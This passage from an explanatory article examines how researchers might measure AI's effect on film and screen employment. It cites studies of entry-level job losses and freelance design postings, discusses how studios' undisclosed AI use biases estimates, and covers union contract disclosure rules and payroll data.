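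The comparison cannot show whether cheaper production leads companies to make more films, which is a more serious limit for the investors' argument. If companies did make more, hairstylists and storyboard artists would both gain, and the difference between them would not reflect that gain. To test this part of the claim, a researcher would have to compare the output of studios that use AI heavily with that of similar studios that do not.

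*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used a version of the first method outside Hollywood, with payroll records covering millions of US workers. After allowing for company-wide changes, it found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 13% relative to less exposed occupations. Employment of older workers in the same occupations did not fall similarly. This supports the fear that AI removes entry-level jobs, but the result comes mainly from occupations such as programming and customer service.

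The evidence closest to screen work comes from a large freelancing website, where Demirci, Hannane and Zhu (2025), in *Who Is AI Replacing?*, found that image generators reduced postings for graphic design and 3D modelling by 17% compared with jobs that AI was less able to do. CVL's executives, who had named 3D modellers as especially vulnerable, may have been right about the direction of the change. But most jobs on such a site are small and go to people working alone, and a studio that needs hundreds of matching shots can't switch to a generator so easily. The study also counted video services among the jobs AI was less able to do, which would be an odd choice now.

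### Undisclosed use

Film production is also hard to study because studios often hide their use of AI. Yoland Yan, whose company ComfyUI helps film-makers use several AI tools together, told the Los Angeles Times that many studios are hiring for AI "but never talk about it in public". They worry about angering audiences and unions. LAist found the same reluctance, especially in animation.

When producers hide their use of AI, its effect tends to look smaller than it is. Suppose that AI cuts effects labour by 20% on the productions that use it, from 100 days to 80. A researcher compares productions that admit using AI with those that do not, but half of the second group used it secretly. The second group then averages 90 days, so the measured reduction is only 11%. If most producers hid their use of AI, the comparison could miss nearly all of the effect.

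The unions know somewhat more than the public about how studios use AI. Studios have met them twice a year since 2023 to discuss it, but the meetings are confidential. According to TechFeed, the studios say they have not yet used AI to replace people completely, and the unions have no evidence that anyone has used it to generate performances. The studios' statement does not rule out using AI to cut a crew from ten people to six. The A.V. Club's *AI has already proven it won't save the movies* notes that the directors' 2026 contract requires companies to tell directors in advance if they will have to use AI. Directors do not have to make that information public.

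Better data already exist. Employers report crew members' hours to the industry's pension and health plans, and studios have to disclose substantial AI-generated material when they register a film's copyright. A researcher who could match the two would know which films used a lot of AI and how many hours their crews worked. The matched data would still leave out most effects artists, who have no union contract, and any use of AI that leaves no generated material in the finished film.
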